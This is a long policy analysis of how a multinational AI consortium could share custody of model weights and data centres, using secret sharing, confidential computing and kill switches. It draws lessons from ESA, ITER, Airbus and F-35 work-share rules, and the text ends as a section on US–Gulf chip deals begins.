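Abecassis and colleagues expect a middle-power partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces. They argue that defence planning shouldn't depend on systems whose owners can revoke the licence to use them. They have American licences in mind, but they also assume, for illustration, that the partnership would license its own models. A defence ministry would presumably want a licence that the other members couldn't revoke. If it got one, the partnership would lose its easiest way to punish a member that misused a model.

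MacAskill hopes that a large lead would reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications and let the project forbid some of them. His draft promises countries in good standing that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, but he doesn't settle what members' armed forces may do with the models.

Licensing rules for national bodies could work well for hospitals and banks but fail to cover militaries, the users most likely to want a dangerous version. A military would probably want the newest model before its public release, on classified machines, and without the refusals that developers train into civilian versions. Each of these demands conflicts with a safeguard. The government would have to fine-tune the model on secret data, and it would be very reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine the result. The nuclear system has a similar gap, because the IAEA's standard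 agreements let a country take material out of routine inspection to fuel submarine reactors.

### Project Tapestry

No group of governments has trained a model under any of these plans, but the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is testing a similar division of work on a small scale through *Project Tapestry*. The partners train a shared base model, from which each can make a national or specialised version that it owns outright.

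Under the plan in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, each site receives the base model, trains it further on local data, and sends back the changes to the weights but not the data. The core team reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and sends out the improved version for another round. Fine-tuning, safety work and deployment can happen locally. Partners with less sensitive data can let the consortium train on it directly, while those with the most sensitive data can reserve it for their own versions of the model.

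Christopher Nguyễn, one of Tapestry's organisers, wants to protect the partners "through the architecture and not just policy". A country with its own copy of the model and its own computers doesn't have to worry that a supplier will change its terms, but nobody could take a dangerous model back from that country. This matters little while the models are small. If Tapestry reached the frontier, every partner would have the weights and set its own safety rules, with no equivalent of Belfield's inspectors.

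The AI Alliance published its first results on 1 September 2026. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together across four sites by exchanging only weights. Training continued at each site when another dropped out. Halving the number of times the sites merged their work, while keeping total training the same, made the result about a third worse. The method is meant to combine countries with very different resources, but the Indian site, which had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

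Training across separate sites has also been slow. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way, but the AI Alliance says newer methods can match conventional training. Keeping data in its home country doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, because models can memorise parts of what they learn from, and sharing the weights may send those parts abroad.

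In an early test of one method, further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A national version could therefore pass a questionnaire from officials and otherwise behave much like the base model. Better fine-tuning may solve this problem. If it doesn't, countries that rely on adapting a base model built by others will have less influence over their AI than the Oxford blueprint suggests.

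Tapestry's partners are mainly universities, companies and non-profits. BharatGen, which receives public money, will anchor India's part. The AI Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin a frontier-scale effort in the summer of 2027 or later, if it can find enough computing power, data and money.

### The Kyoto Vision

Governments have found it easier to agree on access for scientists. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), they pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, scientific data, computing infrastructure and experimental facilities. They also supported new ways of funding science and more help for young researchers.

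Six of MacAskill's nine proposed founders endorsed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The other three, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, aren't on IANS's list, and neither is India. The other signatories include Chile, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the group is much more varied than any of the proposed founding blocs.

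The document was probably easy to sign. It is one page long and, as Curry (2026) points out in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*, doesn't commit the countries to anything specific. The signatories haven't agreed to buy chips together, train a shared model or reserve computing time for one another's scientists. A researcher in Chile may get more computing time because of the document, but only if Chile or one of the other governments decides to pay for it.

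## Joint custody of data centres and model weights

The country that hosts a consortium's data centres could ignore the consortium's votes. If the chips are in the United States and the model weights are in their memory, for example, the US government can lose a vote and keep running the model.

The US government might have legal tools to exert control over a joint AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Lawyers dispute how far these powers reach without approval from Congress or the courts. But a joint project that hired an American company to build its AI would be more exposed to them than one with machines and staff in several countries.

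### Where the machines would stand

| Plan | Location of the machines | Holder of the weights | Who could stop the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, under American security agencies | The partnership, and perhaps licensed national bodies | In practice, the US government |
| MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Every founder has a part, in encrypted form | The leaders of all the founders |
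| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | A few secure sites under an international body | The international body | That body, a large enough minority of members, or a state prepared to attack |

Belfield considers spreading the cluster over several countries but says it would cost more, run less efficiently and be harder to protect. Inspectors would also find it harder to monitor, so the members would have more trouble convincing a rival that they weren't hiding a training run. These are good reasons to use one site, but a single site doesn't protect the allies from the host. There is also little experience with several parties putting their chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which sorts AI models by the number of sites and the number of parties in charge, has only a question mark for that case.

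MacAskill would put half of the machines in the United States to make the project more attractive to Washington. He relies on the kill switches and the encrypted weights to protect the allies from an American takeover. If the United States seized its half, a training run would take about twice as long as it would with all the machines. That would be a modest setback for a country that already has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, much of which could run a finished model. So dividing the machines protects the allies only if the United States can't also take the weights.

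The Multi-Sovereign strategy would begin with existing large training centres and gradually merge them. Many are in the United States, so the international body would at first depend on that country as host. The strategy's last resort is a missile strike on the sites, which it would place far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. A government might threaten a strike to prevent a seizure of power, but would be unlikely to do so over a disputed vote, especially against a country with nuclear weapons.

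### How six of nine founders could unlock a model

Under MacAskill's plan, nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. A footnote to the Forethought note suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of splitting a secret number so that any *t* of *n* people can recover it, but a group of fewer than *t* learns nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

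Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

1. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and writes the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the value at *x* = 0.
2. Country A receives *f*(1) = 10. Country B receives *f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2. Country C receives *f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5.
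3. A and B compare their shares. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. One step back from *x* = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

A can't work out the secret alone. If the slope is 0, the secret is 10; if the slope is 1, the secret is 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. The dealer chose the slope at random, so A's share doesn't make any of these secrets more likely than another.

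For larger groups the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. To require *t* shares, the dealer picks a prime number *p* and random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹ (modulo *p*),

where *s* is the secret. With *t* shares, only one curve fits. With *t* − 1 shares, every possible secret still fits exactly one curve.

Nine founders with a two-thirds rule need *t* = 6, so the curve has five random numbers. Take *p* = 101, a secret of 42 and

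*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 17*x*² + 8*x*³ + 3*x*⁴ + 9*x*⁵.

The first six founders receive 84, 15, 28, 23, 81 and 29. To recover the secret they calculate

6 × 84 − 15 × 15 + 20 × 28 − 15 × 23 + 6 × 81 − 29 = 951,

which leaves 42 after division by 101. Another six founders would use different multipliers and get the same answer. Three founders could lose their shares without locking everyone out, while any four could keep the model locked by refusing to take part.

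The scheme gives all nine founders equal power, which the United States might not accept. Of the 130 groups with at least six founders, 37 don't include the United States, so six allies could unlock the model and run it on their half of the machines. The dealer can easily fix this by writing the secret as the sum of two random-looking numbers, giving one to the United States, and splitting the other so that any five of the eight allies can recover it. Unlocking the model would then require the United States and at least five allies.

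The dealer, the computer that creates the secret, is a weak point because it can keep a copy. Cryptographic methods exist that let several parties generate a secret together without any single machine ever having all of it. The founders would need to use one of these methods or trust whoever set up the system.

### Splitting the key or splitting the weights

The founders could apply this method to the weights themselves or only to the key that decrypts them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Each share of a secret is as large as the secret, so nine shares of the weights would take up 18 terabytes. To use the model, six founders would have to send 12 terabytes to one place, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second. They would also have to make new shares whenever the project changed the model.

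The project could encrypt the weights once, keep the encrypted file in every data centre and give each founder a share of the key, typically 32 bytes long. This would be far more convenient than splitting the weights themselves, and the founders could unlock the model in seconds. But the host would already have the whole encrypted file and would need only the key. If the founders split the weights instead, the host would have to obtain five other countries' files, and breaking the encryption wouldn't help it.

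Cutting the weights file into nine ordinary pieces would be worse than either option. The project would need all nine to run the model, so any one founder could block its use, and each founder could read a ninth of the weights.

Both methods protect a model in storage. During training, however, the weights are in the chips' memory and change at every step, so the host's engineers could copy them before anyone had encrypted the final version. They could also copy the weights whenever the founders unlock the model to run it. The founders can change the key afterwards, but the host would still have any copy it had already made.

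### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is meant to protect a model while it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's B200 chips. The hardware isolates the model from the computer's owner and encrypts traffic between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips. Before anyone sends it secrets, the machine produces a signed record of the software it loaded at startup, which a remote user can check. This process is called attestation.

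The founders could have some control over a model in use if they split the key to its weights through secret sharing. Each would release its share only to a machine that had shown it was running approved software. The American operators could then run the machine without being able to read the weights.

The slowdown from confidential computing seems tolerable. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of the technology, compared the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1 to 3 per cent, but with standard software settings it could slow by 30 or 40 per cent. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because the chips constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt. They tested only a single server, whereas a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips in many servers, and they expect protection to be harder between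 servers.

They measured the overhead of the protection but didn't test whether it works. A host government would be much more dangerous than a dishonest cloud company, since it could take its time dismantling the machines, with help from its intelligence agencies. The signatures also depend on Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. If the US government could make them sign a false record, the founders might send their key shares to a machine that copied the weights. Confidential computing would make cheating slower and easier to notice, but the allies would still be trusting institutions under American law.

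### Off switches

MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder's leader could use the kill switches alone. If so, and if each of nine leaders had a 1 per cent chance each year of using them by mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. If two leaders had to act, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent, although a false alarm could easily frighten several leaders at once. A leader who could act alone could also threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute.

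The leaders also might not know when to act. Hastings-Woodhouse expects technical teams to notice a dangerous development first, and recommends that staff as well as leaders be able to start an emergency pause. In a joint project, staff at an American site would need a way to warn foreign governments without going through American officials.

If a switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. Belfield describes a better mechanism, though as a defence against smuggled chips. Each AI chip would have a small extra processor that needed a regularly renewed digital certificate. Without it, the chip would slow down or stop. If the founders issued the certificates jointly, a host that cut the connection would slow or stop its own chips. But a network failure could also stop the whole project, and a host with enough time might learn to remove or bypass the extra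 processor.

Belfield also describes chips that begin a training run only after every party has approved it. With nine founders, any one of them could block a run. Both features need further research before manufacturers can build them into chips without making the chips slower, more expensive or less secure.

MacAskill also mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, that the United States might accept more easily. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would stop the United States from capturing its allies' chips, but the American chips would still work. Destroying chips would also be expensive, since a leading cluster could cost $20 billion by 2028.

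None of these switches would affect a copy of the weights on other machines. If American officials had copied the model to a private company's data centre, it would keep running there even if the allies shut down the entire project.

### Training across an ocean

Dividing the machines between countries also makes training harder. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers normally train a large model in one data centre because all the chips exchange results at every step and have to wait if those results arrive late.

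Companies already train AI models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has used more than 100,000 chips in this way since it trained Llama 4. All but the slowest 1 per cent of transmissions took at most 40 microseconds within a building and 85 between buildings. Light takes about 30,000 microseconds, roughly 350 times the 85 microseconds between buildings, to travel through 6,000 kilometres of fibre, which is roughly the distance between the eastern United States and Europe.

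The usual solution is to exchange results less often. Project Tapestry's sites, for example, train separately and merge their changes from time to time. Google DeepMind (2026) used a version of this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over such links.

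Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also tested temporarily adding distant chips to a training run in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. With 25 per cent more chips for part of the run, conventional training took 7 per cent longer than with no extra chips, because delays outweighed the additional computing power. The new method finished 10 per cent sooner. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained with the new method did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones. These results are a large improvement on the slow 2022 experiment that Belfield cites, but frontier models are far larger than those tested.

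The fibre may not be the main obstacle. In Reddy's simulations, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre could carry 158 billion values a second if the sites rounded each value to 5 bits. Sending a complete update for a model with a trillion weights would take about six seconds. Reddy tested how many bits were needed on a tiny model, so a large one might need more precision. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI judges a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre technically feasible. That is twice the power Belfield expected a 2030 cluster to need.

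The fast method has a serious drawback for joint custody, because every site has a complete copy of the model. The United States would have all the weights in its half of the machines, even if the founders had split the stored version. The method also lets the remaining sites continue when one drops out. That is useful after a power cut, but it means an ally could no longer stop the training by switching off its data centre in protest.

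The founders could instead put the first half of the model's layers in one country and the second half in another, so that neither host had a complete model. Li and colleagues find this arrangement generally less tolerant of long distances, although it can be the better choice for models made up of many specialised parts. Distance would also slow the model after training, because it produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Each token would require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes at least 60 milliseconds, so a user would get at most about 17 tokens a second. That is fast enough for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but an AI agent writing 100,000 tokens for a task would need more than an hour and a half.

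## Work-share rules at Airbus, ESA, ITER and the F-35

Engineers would rather train a large model at one site than split the training between sites an ocean apart, but the governments paying for it also want jobs and know-how at home. Joint projects in aviation, space and fusion energy have faced this demand for more than fifty years. The European Space Agency (ESA) tries to give each country's firms contracts in proportion to what the country pays. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, the members contribute mostly by building parts of the machine. Airbus began with a fixed share of the work for each partner and later became a single company. In the F-35 fighter programme, firms from the partner countries compete for contracts.

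### ESA's return coefficient

ESA's rule is called geographic return. ESA measures it with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = a country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions.

Ideally, every country would have a coefficient of 1. Suppose three countries pay €1 billion between them, and the agency spends €800 million of it on contracts.

| Country | Pays | Share of contributions | Wins in contracts | Share of contracts | Coefficient |
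|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500m | 50% | €440m | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | €300m | 30% | €240m | 30% | 1.00 |
| C | €200m | 20% | €120m | 15% | 0.75 |

To raise C's coefficient to 1, the agency would have to move €40 million of work to C's firms. B's coefficient is already 1, but its firms receive only 80 cents for every euro B pays, because the agency spent the other €200 million on its own staff and running costs. The UK Government gives Britain's coefficient at the end of 2024 as 0.99. On ESA's definition, this means that British firms' share of the contracts almost matched Britain's share of the contributions, but not necessarily that 99 per cent of the money came back.

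ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, since members want more than construction work. If half of C's contracts were for routine construction and ESA counted them at half their value, C would have €90 million out of a weighted total of €770 million. Its coefficient would fall to about 0.58.

About 20 per cent of ESA members' funding goes to mandatory activities, mainly the science programme, and each country contributes to these according to the size of its economy. The other 80 per cent goes to optional programmes such as rockets, telecommunications and Earth observation, and each government decides how much to put into each one. Italy paid 70 per cent of the cost of the Vega rocket, for example, and Italian companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*. ESA applies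 geographic return to every programme separately, so extra work on satellites can't make up for a shortage of work on rockets.

The rule's main advantage is that it gives governments a reason to fund ESA. A minister can promise that the money will support companies at home and put more into the programmes where those companies are strongest. When critics called for ESA to abolish the rule, its director general, Josef Aschbacher, replied that it was "absolutely important for the Member States" (European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*).

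The rule limits the choice of suppliers. ESA sometimes accepts bids only from companies in specified countries, and it audits companies to check where they make decisions and do the work. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that main contractors have often had to pick subcontractors from a particular country, and that people in the industry frequently blame this for delays. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended phasing out the rule. He argued that it duplicates capacity in small markets and directs money away from the most competitive firms. *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy* notes that European companies are among the main critics, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible, since they also receive the contracts.

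The rule's effect on ESA's costs is harder to estimate. Ariane 6, a rocket built by companies in 13 countries, first flew in July 2024, four years late. But Ariane 5, which European companies built under the same rule, was for many years one of the most successful commercial rockets in the world. Without the rule, some governments would have contributed less, so a more efficient agency might have had a smaller budget.

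ESA is trying to keep contracts in balance with contributions while giving companies more freedom. Under an approach called "Fair Contribution", described in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, companies form whatever teams they like, and governments adjust their contributions once the winners are known. In the example above, A would pay €550 million and C €150 million, bringing every coefficient to 1 without moving any work. But A's government would have to agree to the extra €50 million, and C's companies would gain nothing. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a European space industry statement, describes reform as a delicate balance between faster purchasing and the interests of members, especially those with young space industries. Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure*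 (2024) reports that ESA would apply the approach first to launch contracts and then to satellites.

### Parts instead of money at ITER

ITER's members supply about 90 per cent of the machine in kind, as equipment or services, according to a presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Europe is responsible for five elevenths of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for one eleventh each. France, as the host, pays a fifth of Europe's part, which equals the United States' share.

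Fusion for Energy, the EU body that supplies Europe's parts for ITER, explains how the system works for Europe in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). Each package of work has a fixed value in credits. Fusion for Energy orders the parts from companies and earns the credits as the work reaches agreed milestones, whatever it costs. If a package worth €100 million in credits costs €150 million to make, Europe pays the extra €50 million.

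This protects the other members from one country's overruns, and every member gains experience of building a fusion reactor. But the central organisation can't simply take a package from a slow manufacturer and give it to a better one in another country. When Europe transferred some of its work to Japan, it agreed to pay Japan cash every year. Japan then asked for more, and in January 2014 the two sides settled on an additional €75 million. Fusion for Energy made one of those payments in 2025 and expected to pay the rest in 2026.

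ITER's vacuum vessel shows how one member's problem can hold up everyone. The vessel, a steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction, has nine sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe. Before lowering a sector into place, workers combine it with a thermal shield and with magnet coils from Europe and Japan. They discovered that the edges of some Korean sectors weren't accurate enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. In 2023 they had to lift out a module they had already installed. The European sectors were also late, and the last arrived only in the autumn of 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)).

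Other causes had less to do with dividing the work. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, over-optimistic planning, and parts that were harder to make than expected because nobody had made them before. Becoulet's presentation on the new schedule lists late deliveries, such as the vacuum vessel, and trouble with the regulator. The French nuclear safety authority briefly stopped assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding (Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*).

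When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. The table gives the later plans. Deuterium and tritium are the forms of hydrogen that ITER needs for its main experiments.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium and tritium | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 2020 | 2027 | Roughly €13 billion in total |
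| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €21.2 billion for Europe's part, as estimated at the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25.8 billion for Europe's part, as estimated at the end of 2024 |

The costs aren't directly comparable. Physics Today estimated the €13 billion from Europe's share because the 2010 plan had no official total. The figures for Europe's part come from the European Court of Auditors. TechSpot gives an unofficial total of more than $22 billion, plus $5 billion for the latest delay. In-kind payment is partly responsible for the confusion because it makes a precise total difficult to calculate, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM. Each member knows what its own factories charge, but the project's accounts record credits.

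The nine-year delay to first operation also looks a little worse than it is, because the 2034 start is planned with a more complete machine than the brief test scheduled for 2025, and the main experiments have slipped by four years. But the new plan involves much more work. Fusion for Energy put Europe's part at 69 per cent complete at the end of 2024 and at 51 per cent a year later, after recalculating the figure using the new plan. The auditors note that the ITER Council adopted the 2024 dates as a working plan without formally approving them. According to ITER (2026), the project was still following that plan in June 2026.

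ITER has done better since. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). 凤凰网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that they lowered the 1,400-tonne seventh module between two others in November, with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The members still contribute in kind, so the improvement must come from something else, probably a more realistic schedule and the arrival of most of the difficult parts.

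In-kind contributions also make it hard to remove a member. The EU has imposed sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine, but Russia is still part of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology.

### Airbus before and after the merger

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between a French and a German company. Spain's CASA joined a year later and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German partners then owned 37.9 per cent each, the British 20 per cent and the Spanish 4.2 per cent, and they divided the work in roughly the same proportions. British factories made the wings, German factories much of the fuselage, and Spanish factories parts of the tail. The French partner made the cockpit and assembled most of the aircraft in Toulouse.

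Each Airbus partner was both an owner and a supplier. It sold its parts to the partnership at a negotiated price and kept its real costs secret, so nobody at the centre knew exactly what an aircraft cost to build. A partner could make more money by charging Airbus more for a fuselage than by helping Airbus save. Moving work to a cheaper factory meant taking it from a company that owned part of the business.

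The arrangement's one great strength was that the partners specialised. British factories have made wings for almost every Airbus model since the first, so they had decades to become good at it. The British government left the project in 1969, before the partnership existed, but those that remained kept the British firm Hawker Siddeley as the wing supplier because they needed its skill.

In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS. In 2001 EADS and the British partner turned Airbus into a single company whose management could see all the costs and give orders to all the factories. But engineers in different countries didn't immediately adopt the same working methods.

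The A380 showed how dividing work between countries can go wrong. Each aircraft contains about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg used an older version of the design software than engineers in Toulouse, and the two versions didn't exchange data properly. When fuselage sections arrived in Toulouse with their wiring installed, many of the cables were too short to connect. Airbus flew in German workers to rewire the first aircraft by hand. By October 2006 the A380 was about two years late, and EADS expected the delay to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion over the following years.

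The failure came five years after the merger, so common ownership hadn't been enough to prevent it, and it arose between just two large sites. Airbus could have avoided most of the trouble without moving any jobs by making everyone use the same software. Managers had failed to insist on that, partly because the old national companies still had a lot of independence.

Airbus is nevertheless the most successful of the four projects. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded, and did so again every year from 2019 to 2025. Generous government loans helped, as did its governments' patience and Boeing's mistakes. Still, Airbus became the world's largest airliner manufacturer after starting with national work shares, and it continues to make its aircraft in several countries.

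### Competition for F-35 contracts

Belfield uses the F-35 programme as a model for a US-led AI project. Eight allies joined the aircraft's development in three tiers. Britain, alone in the top tier, paid about $2 billion. In the middle tier, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark were in the bottom tier and paid between roughly $110 million and $175 million each. As Belfield explains, the tiers also reflected how much technology a country received, its firms' ability to bid for subcontracts, and its place in the queue for aircraft.

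The payments gave companies a chance to compete for work but did not guarantee them any. Lockheed Martin, the F-35's American manufacturer, was supposed to choose whichever bid offered the best value. This suited countries with strong aerospace companies. British firms make about 15 per cent of each aircraft by value, far more than Britain's share of the development costs. After some other partners complained that they were winning too little, Lockheed Martin made a concession to geographic return by awarding a limited amount of work without full competition.

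The F-35 went over budget and fell behind schedule despite competition for subcontracts. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to spend $233 billion developing and buying its F-35s. By 2012 the estimate was almost $400 billion for fewer aircraft, and the Pentagon didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024. The main reasons were that factories started production long before testing was finished, one design had to serve three branches of the armed forces, and the software was extremely complicated. The choice of subcontractors seems to have played a small part.

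Developing the F-35 cost about $55 billion. Belfield gives the initial research and development cost as $400 billion and compares it to the cost of a very large AI cluster, but that figure is close to the 2012 estimate for the whole American fleet. The eight allies contributed less than $5 billion to development, though they have since spent much more on buying aircraft. The F-35 is a good precedent for allies who accept American leadership in return for access and contracts, but a weak one for allies who pay a large part of the development cost.

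Turkey's work share in the F-35 made its removal from the programme slower and more expensive but didn't prevent it. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and were the only suppliers of some. In July 2019, after Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system, the United States announced Turkey's removal. American officials feared that the Russian system would gather information about the aircraft, and said the other partners agreed with the decision. They expected to spend more than $500 million on finding new suppliers, and Turkish firms went on making some parts for a few more years. Russia, by contrast, has kept its place in ITER. One difference is that the F-35 had a dominant member that could pay for replacements.

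### What four projects can prove

These histories can't isolate the effect of a work-share rule. ITER's engineers were building a machine nobody had built before, the F-35's were writing millions of lines of new software, and Airbus had to sell its products while the other three had governments as customers. There is also no version of ITER built by a single country to compare with the real one. Four projects would be too few even if they were more alike, and the sample includes only projects with enough government support to survive their worst years.

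Boeing had no treaty obligation to place work on its 787 airliner in particular countries, but it let suppliers in several countries design large sections of the aircraft. Some sections arrived unfinished or didn't fit together properly, and the first customer received its aircraft more than three years late. These problems resemble those of the A380 and the ITER vacuum vessel, which suggests that the danger comes from dividing a design among teams that don't work closely together, whether politicians or managers divide it. National work shares make such a division more likely and harder to undo.

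### Which AI work is easy to divide

As with aircraft wings, the central team can write a specification for a data centre and a company elsewhere can build to it. A Finnish company can put up a building and a Canadian one can supply electricity without knowing how the model works. Members can also divide the collection and checking of data, and much of the later work of adapting a model to national needs.

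A training run is much harder to divide, because one piece of faulty software can spoil the work of every site. The research team is even harder to divide, because researchers change their plans from week to week as experiments fail, so nobody can write a specification for half of the research in advance and send it to another country. If each of ten governments insisted on a tenth of the team, the project could end up with ten groups using different tools and habits, as Airbus's teams in Hamburg and Toulouse did in 2006.

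The work that is easy to divide is also less attractive. Governments want people who know how to build frontier models, and construction contracts won't provide them. If an AI consortium copied ESA's weighting for technological interest, a country that received contracts only for buildings and power stations would have a low return coefficient, and its government would ask for some of the research.

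The members would also have less money to share out than the full budget. Suppose five countries pay €2 billion each, and the project spends €6 billion of this on American chips. Of the remaining €4 billion, the country with the main site receives €2.4 billion in salaries and contracts, and the other four receive €400 million each. The table shows the return coefficients if the members pay equally, and if the host pays more.

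| Arrangement | Host pays | Each other member pays | Host's coefficient | Each other member's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | €2bn | €2bn | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| The host pays extra | €4bn | €1.5bn | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Payments follow the work | €6bn | €1bn | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ESA's Fair Contribution approach, in the last row, lets the project keep its work in one place and still treat every member fairly by ESA's measure. But if votes were proportional to payments, as several of the AI plans suggest, the host would have both the machines and 60 per cent of the votes. An AI consortium that used this approach would therefore need to allocate votes separately from payments. Even with a coefficient of 1, a member's firms would receive only 40 cents for each euro the member paid, because most of the money would go to American chipmakers.

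Members could contribute in kind by lending the project time on their own computers, as the governments behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to do. ITER's experience suggests two problems: the computers would be of different types and ages because governments bought them for other purposes, and a member that delivered late would hold up the rest. Delays would be more expensive than in fusion, because the price of matching the leading cluster rises so quickly.

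Some promised contributions might never arrive. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that EuroHPC, which runs Europe's public supercomputers, was supposed to attract €900 million from private members between 2021 and 2027. By the end of 2024 it had received 0.3 per cent of that, or about €2.7 million, partly because the programmes started late. Still, a project that needs its chips by a certain date would be safer if members paid in cash and one central team bought the equipment. The team could accept a member's equipment if it met the specification, and charge that member in cash if it was late.

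### The Oxford blueprint's core sites

The record mostly supports the blueprint's choice of a few core facilities instead of one per member, though Abecassis and colleagues don't discuss what went wrong at Airbus or ITER. Having a few large sites would mean fewer boundaries between teams and make it harder for a government to demand a small laboratory of its own.

But the number of sites matters less than whether one person can direct them all. ITER has a single site and still suffered badly, because the factories that made its parts answered to seven different members. The A380's wiring problems arose between two sites of one company. Abecassis and colleagues partly address this in their blueprint by proposing appointed leaders who can run the project without waiting for every government to agree. Those leaders would need the power to impose the same software on every site and to move work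 from a failing team, even if that team's government objected.

The blueprint's approach to contributions is less suited to a project with a few core sites. Members could provide money, computers, data or people in agreed amounts, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. That would be flexible, but governments would have to agree on what a dataset or a team of researchers was worth, and each would have reason to overvalue its own. Agreeing on values would be harder than at ITER, where members could estimate the value of a magnet from detailed designs.

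Most members wouldn't have a core site and would want something in return. An AI consortium could borrow ESA's mix of mandatory and optional programmes. Every member would pay for the main model according to the size of its economy, and the central team would decide where to do the work. Countries that wanted a medical or robotics model could pay for it separately and do most of that work at home. Companies from all the member countries could compete to supply buildings and electricity, as companies from F-35 partner countries do for parts of the aircraft.

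Abecassis and colleagues don't suggest which countries should get the core sites. France and Germany both wanted the A380, so Airbus assembled each plane in Toulouse and then flew it to Hamburg to fit the cabin. An AI project could accept a compromise like that for its offices or data centres, but splitting the research team to satisfy two governments would be much more damaging.

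## US–Gulf AI deals and Pax Silica

A government can get a large AI data centre without joining a consortium or arguing over who hosts its core sites. Since May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have negotiated directly with Washington for American AI chips, offering money, electricity and security commitments. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 and has grown quickly. These arrangements are the closest working example of a leading country conditionally extending AI capacity to others, but they give the partners no vote over frontier AI.

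### The 2025 agreements

Exporters need a US government licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped such exports to most countries, and began making deals with individual countries.

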